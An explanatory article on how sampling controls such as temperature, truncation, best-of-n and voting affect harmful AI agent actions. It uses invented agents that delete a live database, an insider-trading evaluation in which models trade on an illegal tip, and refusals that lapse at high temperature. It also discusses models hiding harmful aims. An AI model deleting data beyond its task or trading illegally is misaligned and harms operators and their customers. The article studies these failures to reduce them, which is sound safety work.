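# Inference-time sampling controls and which harmful agent actions they suppress

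## How an agent draws its actions, and where an operator can intervene

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose a series of actions. The model receives a task, selects a tool such as a file browser or a command line, gets the result back and selects again. Each selection usually involves a random draw, so an agent with the same task and the same files may take a harmless step on one run and a destructive one on the next. An operator (the person or company running the agent) can change that draw with inference-time sampling controls, which apply while the trained model is running and don't require retraining it. The operator can make the draw less random, make several draws and filter them, take a vote among them, or bring in other models. These controls eliminate some harmful actions and have almost no effect on others, depending mostly on how probable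 the action was to begin with.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to free disk space on a server that is nearly full. Two directories take up most of the disk, one holding a cache and the other holding the live customer database. Deleting either would free the space, but the system can rebuild only the cache by itself.

### From tokens to a tool call

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently across runs, describes the cycle. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one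 token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

Their toy example is a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, will look up the order every time. Sampling uses a pseudo-random number to choose a token in proportion to the probabilities, so it will deny the request about once in fifty runs, even if the customer and the model stay the same.

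*How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model only writes text and the operator's code runs every operation. The operator supplies a list of tools and the form their inputs take. The model writes a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The operator's code reads the request, runs the operation and sends the result back as new text, and the loop continues until the model stops requesting tools. In the disk-space case, the agent might have a tool for deleting directories, and its two possible requests could be identical up to the directory name. The server being slow for an afternoon and the customer records being deleted would then differ by only one or two tokens in the request.

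The gap between request and execution matters for most of the controls, because it lets an operator draw ten requests, compare them, and execute one or none. The discarded requests have no effect on the server. But the gap exists only where the operator's own code runs the tool. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the operator sees the request. An operator who wants to filter or vote on actions therefore has to run the dangerous ones in its own code.

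### Why identical inputs can give different actions

Sampling, the most direct cause, uses a pseudo-random number generator, which is a deterministic program that starts from a number called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same weights, text, decoder and seed will produce the same tokens, as long as the underlying arithmetic also matches. An operator can therefore use a fixed seed to replay an incident. The seed determines which draw comes up but doesn't change the probability of a bad draw in the next new situation, so fixing it is not a safety measure.

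A model's answers can still vary with sampling switched off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that a large open model, Qwen3-235B, gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times with greedy decoding on the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The researchers traced this to how servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which slightly shifts the scores. After the researchers swapped in routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

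The effect of this sort of noise on an agent's choice seems to depend on how close the choice was. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise across several processors, batch sizes and models, and found that it barely moved token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between about 0.2 and 0.8. It can therefore tip a near-tie, while a token that is far more likely than the others should stay the most likely. Long outputs contain more near-ties. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites earlier work which found that consistency between runs falls as outputs get longer, and links this to the greater variability of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

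Runs can also differ simply because their inputs differ. An engineer may type the same request on Monday and Tuesday, but the agent also reads the list of directories, and by Tuesday the cache may have shrunk from 40 gigabytes to 2. The model then faces a different choice. Live databases, search results and clocks have the same effect, and fixing the seed does not prevent them from changing.

### Random-draw failures and reliable failures

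"The same situation" means the same context, which is all the input available to the model when it chooses an action: the instructions, the history so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The single-draw harm rate, p, is the probability that one draw, in a fixed context and at fixed settings, is the harmful action.

An action is many tokens long, and p covers the whole of it, including any reasoning that the model writes first. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the disk-space agent writes one line of reasoning before its request. In nine runs out of ten the line describes the database as in use, and the agent then asks to delete it 1% of the time. In the tenth run the line describes the database as an old copy, and then the agent asks to delete it 80% of the time. This gives

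p = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089,

or about 9%. Nine-tenths of that risk comes from the bad line of reasoning, well before the token that names the directory.

Nobody can compute this sum for a real agent. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens. So testers have to estimate p by running the same context many times and counting the outcomes.

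A random-draw failure is a harmful action with a low p in its context, so most repeats would be safe. The agent above has a failure of this kind. A reliable failure is a harmful action with a p near 1 in its context, so nearly every repeat produces it. Adding an out-of-date note to the server's documentation that describes everything in the database directory as temporary might be enough to turn the agent's random-draw failure into a reliable one. The same model with the same tools might then ask to delete the database in 99 runs out of 100. Both terms therefore describe an action in a context, and one model can have both kinds of failure. The terms mark the two ends of a scale, so an action with an intermediate p, such as 0.6, is neither.

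Deliberate and accidental harm can each be rare or near-certain, so how reliably an agent takes a harmful action doesn't show whether it intended the harm. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran fixed models many times on the same tasks and divided their errors into a consistent part and a part that varied between runs. They equate failures dominated by the consistent part with misalignment, meaning that the model pursues a goal its makers didn't intend. Their measurements establish the consistency, but the goal is an interpretation. The agent with the out-of-date note is a counterexample, because it deletes the database almost every time as a result of bad information. A model with a harmful aim, on the other hand, might act on it in only one draw out of fifty.

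A sampling control acts on an action's probability, whether or not the harm is deliberate. If a mistake and an act of sabotage each have a 2% chance of being drawn, a majority vote over independent draws removes them equally well. Intent still matters a great deal for other purposes, such as predicting what the model will do elsewhere or whether it will word a harmful request so that a reviewer lets it through.

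Hägele and colleagues also observe that drawing again often fixes a model's failure, and all of these controls are meant to exploit this. Which failures they can fix depends on the context, because a control that reshapes or combines draws can only work with what the model's distribution contains there. For the agent with a p of 9%, a safe request turns up in about 91 draws out of 100, so almost any sensible way of choosing among a few draws will find one. For the agent with the misleading note, a safe request turns up only about once in 100 draws, so a second or even a tenth draw will very probably repeat the first, and a vote among them would choose the deletion.

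### The controls and what each one needs

The controls sit around the model, in the decoder or in the operator's own code, and they leave the model's weights alone.

Temperature sharpens the distribution over next tokens when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1, with greedy decoding as the limit at zero. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping either a fixed number of the most probable ones (top-k) or just enough of them to reach a set share of the total probability (top-p). An operator needs access to the model's sampling settings to change either. The University of New Mexico's teaching guide *The temperature parameter* (2026) demonstrates the effect of temperature by asking a model for an unconventional cat's name three times at each of three temperatures. At 0.2 every answer was a version of "Sir Whiskerflame", and at 1.4 "SpaghettiOs" and "Zorblax" appeared.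 The low setting produced the most probable answer more reliably, which helps only if that answer is a good one.

In best-of-n, the operator draws n candidate actions, has a scorer rate them, and runs the one with the highest score. The scorer may be another model or a fixed rule, but it must be able to rate good actions above bad ones, such as deleting the cache above deleting the database. If every candidate is bad, best-of-n still runs a bad one unless the operator lets the scorer reject them all. When the scorer rejects them all, which is called abstention, the operator's code runs nothing and hands the decision to a safe default or to a person.

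Resample-and-vote also draws several actions from one model in one context, but it takes the most common one, so it needs no scorer. To count the votes, the operator's code has to recognise when two requests amount to the same thing. For example, one draw may be a request to delete the cache directory and another a request to delete every file inside it. Hydari and Iqbal warn against confusing such differences in wording with differences in what the agent does. If the code counts reworded requests as different actions, it will split the safe majority. Comparing requests is fairly easy when they have fixed fields and harder when they are free-form shell commands.

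An ensemble combines calls to different models, for instance by requiring a second company's model to propose the same deletion before the agent carries it out. It helps only to the extent that the second model doesn't fail in the same contexts as the first. Of the four controls, only an ensemble adds another model's distribution over actions. A scorer in best-of-n may add outside judgment, but it can only rank the first model's candidates.

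An operator can't always meet the first of these requirements, access to the settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, for customers who use Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped support for temperature, top-p and top-k, which its predecessor accepted. A request that includes them still goes through, but the values have no effect, so an operator could wrongly believe that a low temperature was in force. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, says that support for such parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had sent GPT-5 mini a request with a temperature of 0.2 posted the resulting error message, which said that the model accepted only the default value of 1. With models like these, an operator can use only the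 controls that work by making more calls, which take more time and money but don't require access to the settings.

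## Measuring whether a harmful action is a random draw or a reliable choice

An operator deciding which of these controls to use needs to know p in the contexts where the harm happens. Safety tests usually report a cruder figure, such as that the agent did something harmful in 1% of its runs. Agents with the same overall rate can respond to the controls in completely different ways.

### Three agents with the same average

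Suppose three versions of the disk-space agent each work on thousands of servers, and each server is a different context. Agent A asks to delete the live database 1% of the time on every server. Agent B always asks to delete it on 1% of the servers, perhaps those with the out-of-date note in their documentation, and never on the rest. Agent C asks 10% of the time on 10% of the servers and never on the rest. The agents are invented, and all the arithmetic about them is the author's own.

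All three agents have an average harm rate of 1%. If a tester runs each agent once on each of 10,000 servers, each will request about 100 deletions. Using a million servers wouldn't distinguish them either, because each agent has a 1-in-100 chance of failing in a single run on a new server. The tester might still guess how they differ by reading the failures instead of just counting them, and noticing that all of B's come from servers with the same note.

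### The two-run test

Running the same 10,000 contexts a second time separates the agents. In a context with harm rate p, two independent runs both fail with probability p². Over many contexts, the share in which both runs fail is therefore the mean of p², which is larger when the same average harm is concentrated in fewer contexts.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate p | 1% in every context | 100% in 1% of contexts | 10% in 10% of contexts |
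| Average harm rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean of p² | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Contexts in 10,000 where both runs fail | about 1 | about 100 | about 10 |
| Share of first-run failures that repeat | 1% | 100% | 10% |

These counts will vary by chance, but not enough to mistake one for another. A's count would nearly always be between 0 and 3, C's between about 4 and 17, and B's between about 80 and 120.

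The second run also takes much less compute than the first, because only a context that failed the first time can fail both times. The tester needs to rerun only about 100 of the 10,000 contexts.

The test works only if the second run is a fresh draw from the same context. The tester has to save the whole context and replay it exactly, but with a new seed, since reusing the old seed would make every agent look like B. The tester also needs to check the grading, because a grader that mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one will probably make the same mistake twice, which inflates the count.

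Two runs still can't distinguish some distributions of p. Suppose an agent always deletes the database in 9 contexts out of 10,000 and has a p of about 0.9% in the rest. Like C, it averages 1% and produces about 10 double failures. A third run of those 10 contexts would tell the two agents apart, because about 9 would fail again, compared with about 1 for C. So it makes sense to keep rerunning the contexts that have failed twice, since there are few of them.

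### How many contexts and how many repeats

Suppose a tester picks one server, runs the agent there 300 times and sees no deletion. If p were 1% in that context, the chance of 300 safe runs in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. But this bound covers that one context. For agent B, a randomly chosen server has a 99% chance of being one where it never deletes anything, and 300 clean runs there reveal nothing about the servers where it always does.

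By the same calculation, using the same 300 runs on 300 different servers gives a 95% chance of hitting at least one of B's bad servers, and the same chance of seeing a failure from A or C. One run in each of many contexts is therefore a better way to find out whether an agent fails at all.

This is also true of estimating the average. With m contexts and k repeats in each, the variance of the estimated average is

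(variance of p across contexts) / m + (mean of p(1 − p)) / (m × k).

Repeating runs in the same context reduces only the second term. With a budget of 10,000 runs, running B once in each of 10,000 contexts estimates its average with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Running it 100 times in each of 100 contexts gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. The split makes no difference for agent A, because its p is the same in every context.

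Repeats are useful once a failure has turned up. A tester could run 300 contexts once, which would produce about three failures for any of the three agents, and then run each failing context another 20 times. If all 20 repeats fail, p in that context is above about 86% with 95% confidence. Agent C would fail about two of the 20 repeats, and agent A would usually fail none. The estimate of p should leave out the original failure, since the tester used it to select the context.

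Running every context the same moderate number of times can be misleading. If agent A runs ten times in each of 1,000 contexts, about 91 contexts will show exactly one failure, an apparent harm rate of 10% in each of them. On a chart, A will look a lot like agent C, although A's true p is 1% in every context. Contexts with two or more failures distinguish the agents better, with about 4 expected for A and 26 for C.

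Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) correct for this effect in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, a study of how consistently agents decide moral dilemmas. They run each context 100 times and calculate the variance of the observed rates across contexts. They then subtract the variance that the draws alone would produce, p(1 − p)/100, using the average rate in place of the unknown p. Even with 100 draws, the observed rate of an action with a p of 50% varies by about 5 percentage points by chance.

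### Error-incoherence in the Hot Mess study

Hägele and colleagues, whose study appeared in January 2026, applied a similar idea to real models. They started from the bias-variance split, which statisticians usually use to describe how a model's predictions change when somebody retrains it. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the right answer, and variance is the scatter of individual predictions around that average. Here the predictions are one fixed model's repeated answers to a question, and the split is

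error = bias² + variance,

and error-incoherence is the sum of the variance over all questions divided by the sum of the error. At 0, every error is consistent. At 1, every error comes from variation between repeats.

In squared-error form this is easy to work out for the three agents. Score a harmful action as 1 and a safe one as 0, with 0 as the target. In a context with harm rate p, the average outcome is p, so the squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to p. Across contexts,

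error-incoherence = 1 − (mean of p²) / (mean of p).

Error-incoherence in this form is 99% for A, 90% for C and 0% for B. It is the share of first-run failures that disappear on a second run, because the fraction subtracted from 1 is the share that repeat.

The study used squared error for its coding tasks, where a failed unit test stands in for a harmful action. For multiple-choice questions, its main measure was a version based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In this version, bias is the divergence between the correct answer and a geometric average of the model's answers, and variance is the mean divergence between that average and the individual answers. The trends looked similar under both measures, but a value of 90% in the divergence version doesn't mean that 90% of failures would disappear on a rerun.

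The tasks were GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; MMLU, a general-knowledge test; SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real software bugs; and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would object to being switched off. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Each question had at least 30 samples, which gave stable averages across a set of questions but not necessarily for a single question.

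For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples were three draws with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before the question. This matters if p refers to one fixed context. Suppose a model always answers wrongly with five of the example sets and always correctly with the other five. The context fully determines its answer, but the squared-error measure would give an error-incoherence of 50%. The coding and safety tasks don't have this problem, because the researchers reran the same input.

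Their clearest result is that, across all the models and tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or the agents took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also split the answers to each question at the median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but almost the same accuracy or score, so differences in difficulty between questions can't fully explain the result. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes error-incoherence. Some questions may have several wrong answers that take a long argument to reach and only one that takes a short argument, which would make the longer half more varied whatever model was answering. Setting a larger reasoning budget, which makes a model think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

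The researchers also tested averaging several answers from the same model, which they call ensembling. They had o4-mini answer every GPQA question 320 times, giving a probability for each option every time, and averaged the answers in groups of E, up to 32. They then compared ten non-overlapping groups of each size. Variance fell as 1/E and bias stayed the same. Statistical theory predicts this for independent draws, so the result mostly confirms that o4-mini's repeated answers behaved that way.

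For the three agents, averaging ten draws would cut the squared error from 0.01 to about 0.0011 for A and 0.0019 for C, but leave it at 0.01 for B. An agent can't carry out an average of ten requests, such as one-tenth of a database deletion, so these figures aren't harm rates, and an operator still needs a rule that turns ten requests into one action. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is impractical for agents acting in the world, where the state usually can't be reset. The operator therefore can't rerun a whole task on a live server, but can still draw several requests for the next action before executing any.

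The study offers limited evidence about harmful actions because it mostly measured wrong answers and failed unit tests. The safety questions asked models what they would do, which may differ from what they do when they can use tools. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every draw, but the researchers picked that example because its variance was among the highest in the set. The measure also needs a known correct outcome, so it can't easily cover hidden or open-ended goals. The tested models were current in summer 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the measured values may no longer hold.

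### The dispute over its conclusions

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, a LessWrong user, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). He argued that the study defines incoherence as the share of error due to variance, but draws conclusions that depend on the word's everyday meaning. He gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high incoherence should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals contrary to his interests.

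If his second number is the squared bias, this is almost exactly an agent with a p of 0.1% in every context. Sampling controls would work very well on that agent because nearly every failure would disappear on a rerun. RobertM is still right that the number doesn't explain why the agent fails.

He also disputed the claim that larger models are often more incoherent, saying that in most of the experiments coherence rose with size or didn't change. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that two of the three main settings showed a robust positive relationship between intelligence and incoherence. But one of those two was a survey in which a few people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by their own impressions. The other used tiny models, of at most about 5 million parameters, trained to imitate an optimisation procedure. Only the third setting tested actual language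 models, and their incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest. RobertM seems to have the stronger argument about language models.

They also disagreed about a model that deliberately hides a harmful aim. RobertM wrote that the paper more or less assumes such a model away. Sohl-Dickstein answered that it would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause a particular outcome that nobody wanted. That holds only if the test includes contexts in which the model acts on its aim. Agent B, tested only on servers without the misleading note, would show no error, and therefore no bias or variance.

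The two sides converged on some points. Another author, replying under RobertM's post, agreed that the writing had overstated some implications and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The abstract listed for the ICLR 2026 conference uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. The revised blog post describes the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. RobertM didn't object to the finding about length, and wrote that the paper could have honestly reported it.

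### How p is spread over contexts in real models

Real agents are unlikely to match A, B or C exactly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on the spread of p in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict failures that only appear after a model has handled far more queries than its testers tried. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behaviour, which is p with the query as the context. In their main experiments, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models were to give harmful information.

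For many queries, the model refused on most draws, but p was still above zero, often below 1%. Much of the total risk often came from the few queries with the highest p. This looks like a mixture of the invented agents, with a low random risk in many contexts and a much higher risk in a few.

Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that in the tail of highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. In an invented example, suppose the highest p in a typical batch of 100 queries is 0.01%, and the line implies that −log p halves with every tenfold increase in queries, which is the same as taking the square root of p. The highest p would then be about 1% in 1,000 queries, 10% in 10,000 and 32%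 in 100,000. A tester who ran the first 100 queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, their forecasts of the single highest p missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Their method also underestimated the highest p less often, 34% of the time compared with 72%, and an underestimate makes the risk look lower than it is. Each forecast relies on only ten scores, so one unusual query can shift it considerably.

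Applying this method to agents takes care because it assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. It wouldn't account for a misleading note that appears only after the tests. Most of the measurements also used the model's token probabilities for a specific harmful sentence, or for a key word in it, which takes only one pass through the model. This doesn't work for an agent that reasons before it acts, and repeated sampling takes far more compute.

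Libert and colleagues sampled agents' actions repeatedly, with nine newer models in three simulated jobs. Their scenarios are dilemmas with no agreed right answer, so they measured how often an agent chose a particular action, not how often it did harm. In one, an agent for a financial service could either disclose a detail of its data policy or send the customer to a web page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed it nearly every time at every level of sensitivity, while most of the models had average rates fairly close to 50%.

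The researchers interpret those middling rates as the same prompt producing opposite choices about half the time. That doesn't quite follow, because they averaged each rate over five wordings of the scenario, and wording alone sometimes moved the rate by more than 50 percentage points. A model that always disclosed under some wordings and never under others could also average about 50%. The same problem arose with agents A and B, whose action was much rarer.

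Changing the facts of the case also had a large effect. In another scenario, the agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined one because of the cost. Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96% of the time when the extra charge was trivial and 2% of the time when it was half her monthly pension. A tester who tried only one of these prices would have got a precise estimate of p that was badly wrong for the other price.

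## Lowering the temperature and cutting off unlikely tokens

Temperature and truncation add the least overhead of the controls, because the operator only changes a setting and makes no extra calls to the model. Both can work very well on random-draw failures. But they favour tokens that were already probable, whether or not those tokens are harmful, and in some contexts that makes a harmful action more likely.

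### What temperature does to the odds

The decoder divides every token's score by the temperature before it applies softmax, as Future AGI, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, explains in a guide to the setting. If token i has the score sᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

P(i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax. A smaller T widens the gaps between the scores, and a larger T narrows them.

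If the choice is between a harmful token and a safe one, the sum cancels out and leaves a simple rule. The odds of the harmful token are its probability divided by the safe token's probability, and moving from a temperature of 1 to T raises those odds to the power 1/T:

odds at T = (odds at 1)^(1/T).

At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the odds are squared. A harmful token with a probability of 1% goes from odds of 1/99 to 1/9,801, and its probability falls to about 0.01%. A harmful token with a probability of 60% goes from odds of 1.5 to 2.25, and its probability rises to about 69%. As T approaches zero, the first probability goes to 0 and the second to 1, which is greedy decoding.

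With more than two tokens, the rule still holds for the ratio between any pair. The effect of lowering the temperature then depends on whether the harmful token is the most probable one, which it can be with far less than half of the total probability. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, the agent denied the request with a probability of 1.9%, well below the other three options. By the formula, this falls to 0.08% at T = 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at T = 2.

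### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Truncation removes the unlikely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their total probability to reach a threshold, such as 0.95. (This p is unrelated to the harm rate p.) Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the highest token probability.

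Top-k, top-p or min-p could each remove the denial in the customer-support example. Top-k does it with k = 3. Top-p does it with a threshold of 0.95, because the three most probable options add up to 0.981. Min-p does it with a fraction of 0.1, because the denial's probability of 0.019 is below 0.0637, a tenth of the most probable option's 0.637. Each method sets the denial's probability to exactly zero, which lowering the temperature does only in the limit of zero temperature. But the remaining options become slightly more probable. Escalating the case goes from 20.2% to 20.6%, so if that had been the harmful option, truncation would have made harm slightly more likely.

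Top-k also doesn't adjust to how confident the model is. With k = 40, it keeps a harmful token at 1% even if a single safe token has the other 99%. Top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.1 would both remove the harmful token. If the harmful token has 60% and the safe one 40%, top-p and min-p at those settings keep both, and top-p at 0.5 would keep only the harmful one.

The order of the steps matters too. In 2025, Google's documentation for Firebase, its app development platform, listed the order for Gemini models as top-k, then top-p, then a draw at the chosen temperature. With that order, a high temperature can't bring back a token that truncation removed. Other software may apply the temperature first. In the customer-support example at T = 2, the three most probable options would then add up to only 0.92, so top-p at 0.95 would keep the denial and the agent would choose it 7.9% of the time, rather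 than never, as with Google's order.

Agents A, B and C cause the same average harm, but these settings affect them differently. Suppose each agent chooses the directory with a single token, either cache or database, and that B's probabilities are exactly 0 or 1.

| Setting | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 9.1% | 1% | 2.5% |
| T = 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.12% |
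| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| T = 1 with top-p at 0.95 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

Top-p has no effect on C because the safe token has a 90% probability on the affected servers. This is below the threshold, so the decoder also keeps the harmful token. A threshold of 0.85 would remove the harmful token. No setting in the table affects B.

### Why token odds are not action odds

An agent's action usually depends on many tokens, and the decoder applies the temperature to each token separately. As a result, lowering the temperature can make an unlikely action more common instead of rarer.

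Suppose the agent can open its reasoning in three ways. One opening has a probability of 40% and always leads it to delete the database. The other two have 30% each and always lead it to delete the cache. Ordinary sampling gives 40% harm. Greedy decoding takes the most probable opening every time and gives 100% harm, even though the safe action was the more probable one overall. At T = 0.5 the harm rate is

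0.4² / (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.47.

If temperature sharpened the odds of whole actions, the harm rate would instead have fallen from 40% to about 31%. If the 40% opening were safe and the other two were harmful, greedy decoding would cut the harm rate from 60% to zero. An operator who knows only that p is 40% or 60% therefore can't predict how a lower temperature will change it, and has to measure p again at the new setting.

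In the earlier disk-space example, the agent described the database as an old copy in one run out of ten and then asked to delete it 80% of the time. In the other nine runs it asked 1% of the time. Treating each of these as a single choice between two tokens, T = 0.5 shrinks the bad line of reasoning from 10% to 1.2%, but raises the chance of deletion after it from 80% to 94%. This gives

p ≈ 0.988 × 0.0001 + 0.012 × 0.94 ≈ 0.012,

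so the harm rate drops from about 9% to about 1%. Top-p at 0.95 does much worse. It removes the 1% deletion after the good line, but keeps both lines of reasoning and both requests after the bad one, which leaves a p of 8%. Each step on the way to the deletion was likely enough to survive.

### A temperature sweep on insider trading

Libert and colleagues tested whether temperature affects a harmful agent action, using a published scenario by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. A model working as a stock-trading agent is under pressure to perform and receives a tip that it can't legally trade on. After a scripted history, the model makes a single decision, and it violates the rule if it makes the trade. Libert and colleagues listed seven models and eleven temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 300 runs of each combination and truncation switched off.

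| Model | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, rising to 53.3% at T = 0.6, then falling |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, rising to about 30% from T = 0.7 upwards |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59–76% throughout, falling slightly as T rises |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | indistinguishable from zero throughout |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no rate stated |

The researchers list Llama 3.3 among the models they sampled but, oddly, describe results for only the other six. An earlier summary of the experiment, *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), covers six models and doesn't mention Llama. The model does trade on the tip. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* reports a violation rate above 85% on the published prompt, and when Libert and colleagues reworded the scenario at a fixed temperature of 0.7, the rate ranged from 0%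 to 88.7%. Neither result shows how temperature affects the model's violation rate.

Lowering the temperature reduced violations by both DeepSeek and Qwen, but mainly at low settings. Going from 0.6 to 0 removed about nine-tenths of DeepSeek's violations. More than half of the rise in Qwen's violation rate occurred between 0 and 0.3, and Henselmans and Prinzhorn also found that both models' rates rose most sharply below 0.3. An operator who lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.5 would have gained little with Qwen and possibly nothing with DeepSeek, whose violation rate was already about 50% at 0.5.

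Mistral violated slightly more often as the temperature fell, as the two-option rule predicts when an action's probability is above one half. Henselmans and Prinzhorn suggested that randomness can sometimes help a model leave a path that leads to harm. A majority vote would probably also make Mistral violate more often, since most of its draws are violations.

But the rule gets the size of the effects wrong. If Mistral's decision were a single choice between two tokens and it violated 59% of the time at T = 1, it would violate about 97% of the time at T = 0.1, but its rate never went above 76%. The rule doesn't explain DeepSeek's peak either, because in a two-token choice the less probable option keeps getting more likely as T rises. A choice among several openings could produce such a peak. In an invented example, suppose that at T = 1 one safe opening has a probability of 40%, a harmful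 one has 39%, and seven other safe ones have 3% each. Greedy decoding never chooses the harmful opening. Sampling chooses it about 48% of the time at T = 0.5, but only 39% at T = 1, because the seven unlikely openings are chosen more often at the higher temperature.

The flat lines at zero are harder to interpret. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS may have learnt to recognise this well-known scenario and refuse it, in which case the zeros would be weak evidence about other dilemmas. GPT-5's temperature also may not have changed. GPT-5 mini accepted only the default value of 1, according to an error message posted on OpenAI's developer forum. If the same restriction applied to the GPT-5 model in the sweep, and software between the researchers and OpenAI dropped the value without an error, all eleven GPT-5 results would be repeats at one temperature.

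Testers often set the temperature to zero to make their results reproducible. A tester who did so with DeepSeek would have reported a violation rate of about 5% for an agent that violated about half the time at a temperature of 0.6. Henselmans and Prinzhorn recommend testing over the whole range of temperatures that operators might use. For an operator with one agent, testing only at the temperature it will run at takes fewer runs and measures the violation rate that matters more to that operator.

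### High temperature and refusals

The sweep stopped at a temperature of 1, but *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) went up to 2 to test whether models keep refusing harmful requests when the text becomes more random. High temperatures used to produce nonsense, but newer truncation methods such as min-p keep the text coherent, so operators who want varied output can now use higher temperatures.

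The researchers tested seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, on 2,650 chat prompts. About half of the prompts called for a refusal. They first ran each model with greedy decoding and noted which prompts it refused, then sampled each prompt ten times at each of three temperatures. A panel of three other models judged the answers by majority vote.

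At T = 2, the models gave a coherent refusal to 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. The lowest figure was 84%, for Qwen3.8-27B on a set of adversarial prompts, and the highest was 98%. When each refused prompt was sampled ten times, between 14.5% and 38.2% of them got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal, depending on the model and the set of prompts. The ten-sample measure is more relevant to an agent that faces the same request repeatedly, because one lapse may be enough to do damage.

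If every refused prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each draw, about 57% of prompts would lose it at least once in ten draws. The observed figures are well below that, perhaps because the lapses are concentrated in a minority of prompts, as the harm is with agent C. But Howard and colleagues counted garbled output as a lost refusal in the 91.9% figure and left it out of the ten-sample figure, which could explain much of the difference.

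Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 requests in one harmful set under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of its samples on refused prompts differed from the greedy wording within the first four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known way of starting a refusal. This is some evidence that refusals depend heavily on their first few tokens, much as the opening matters in the disk-space example.

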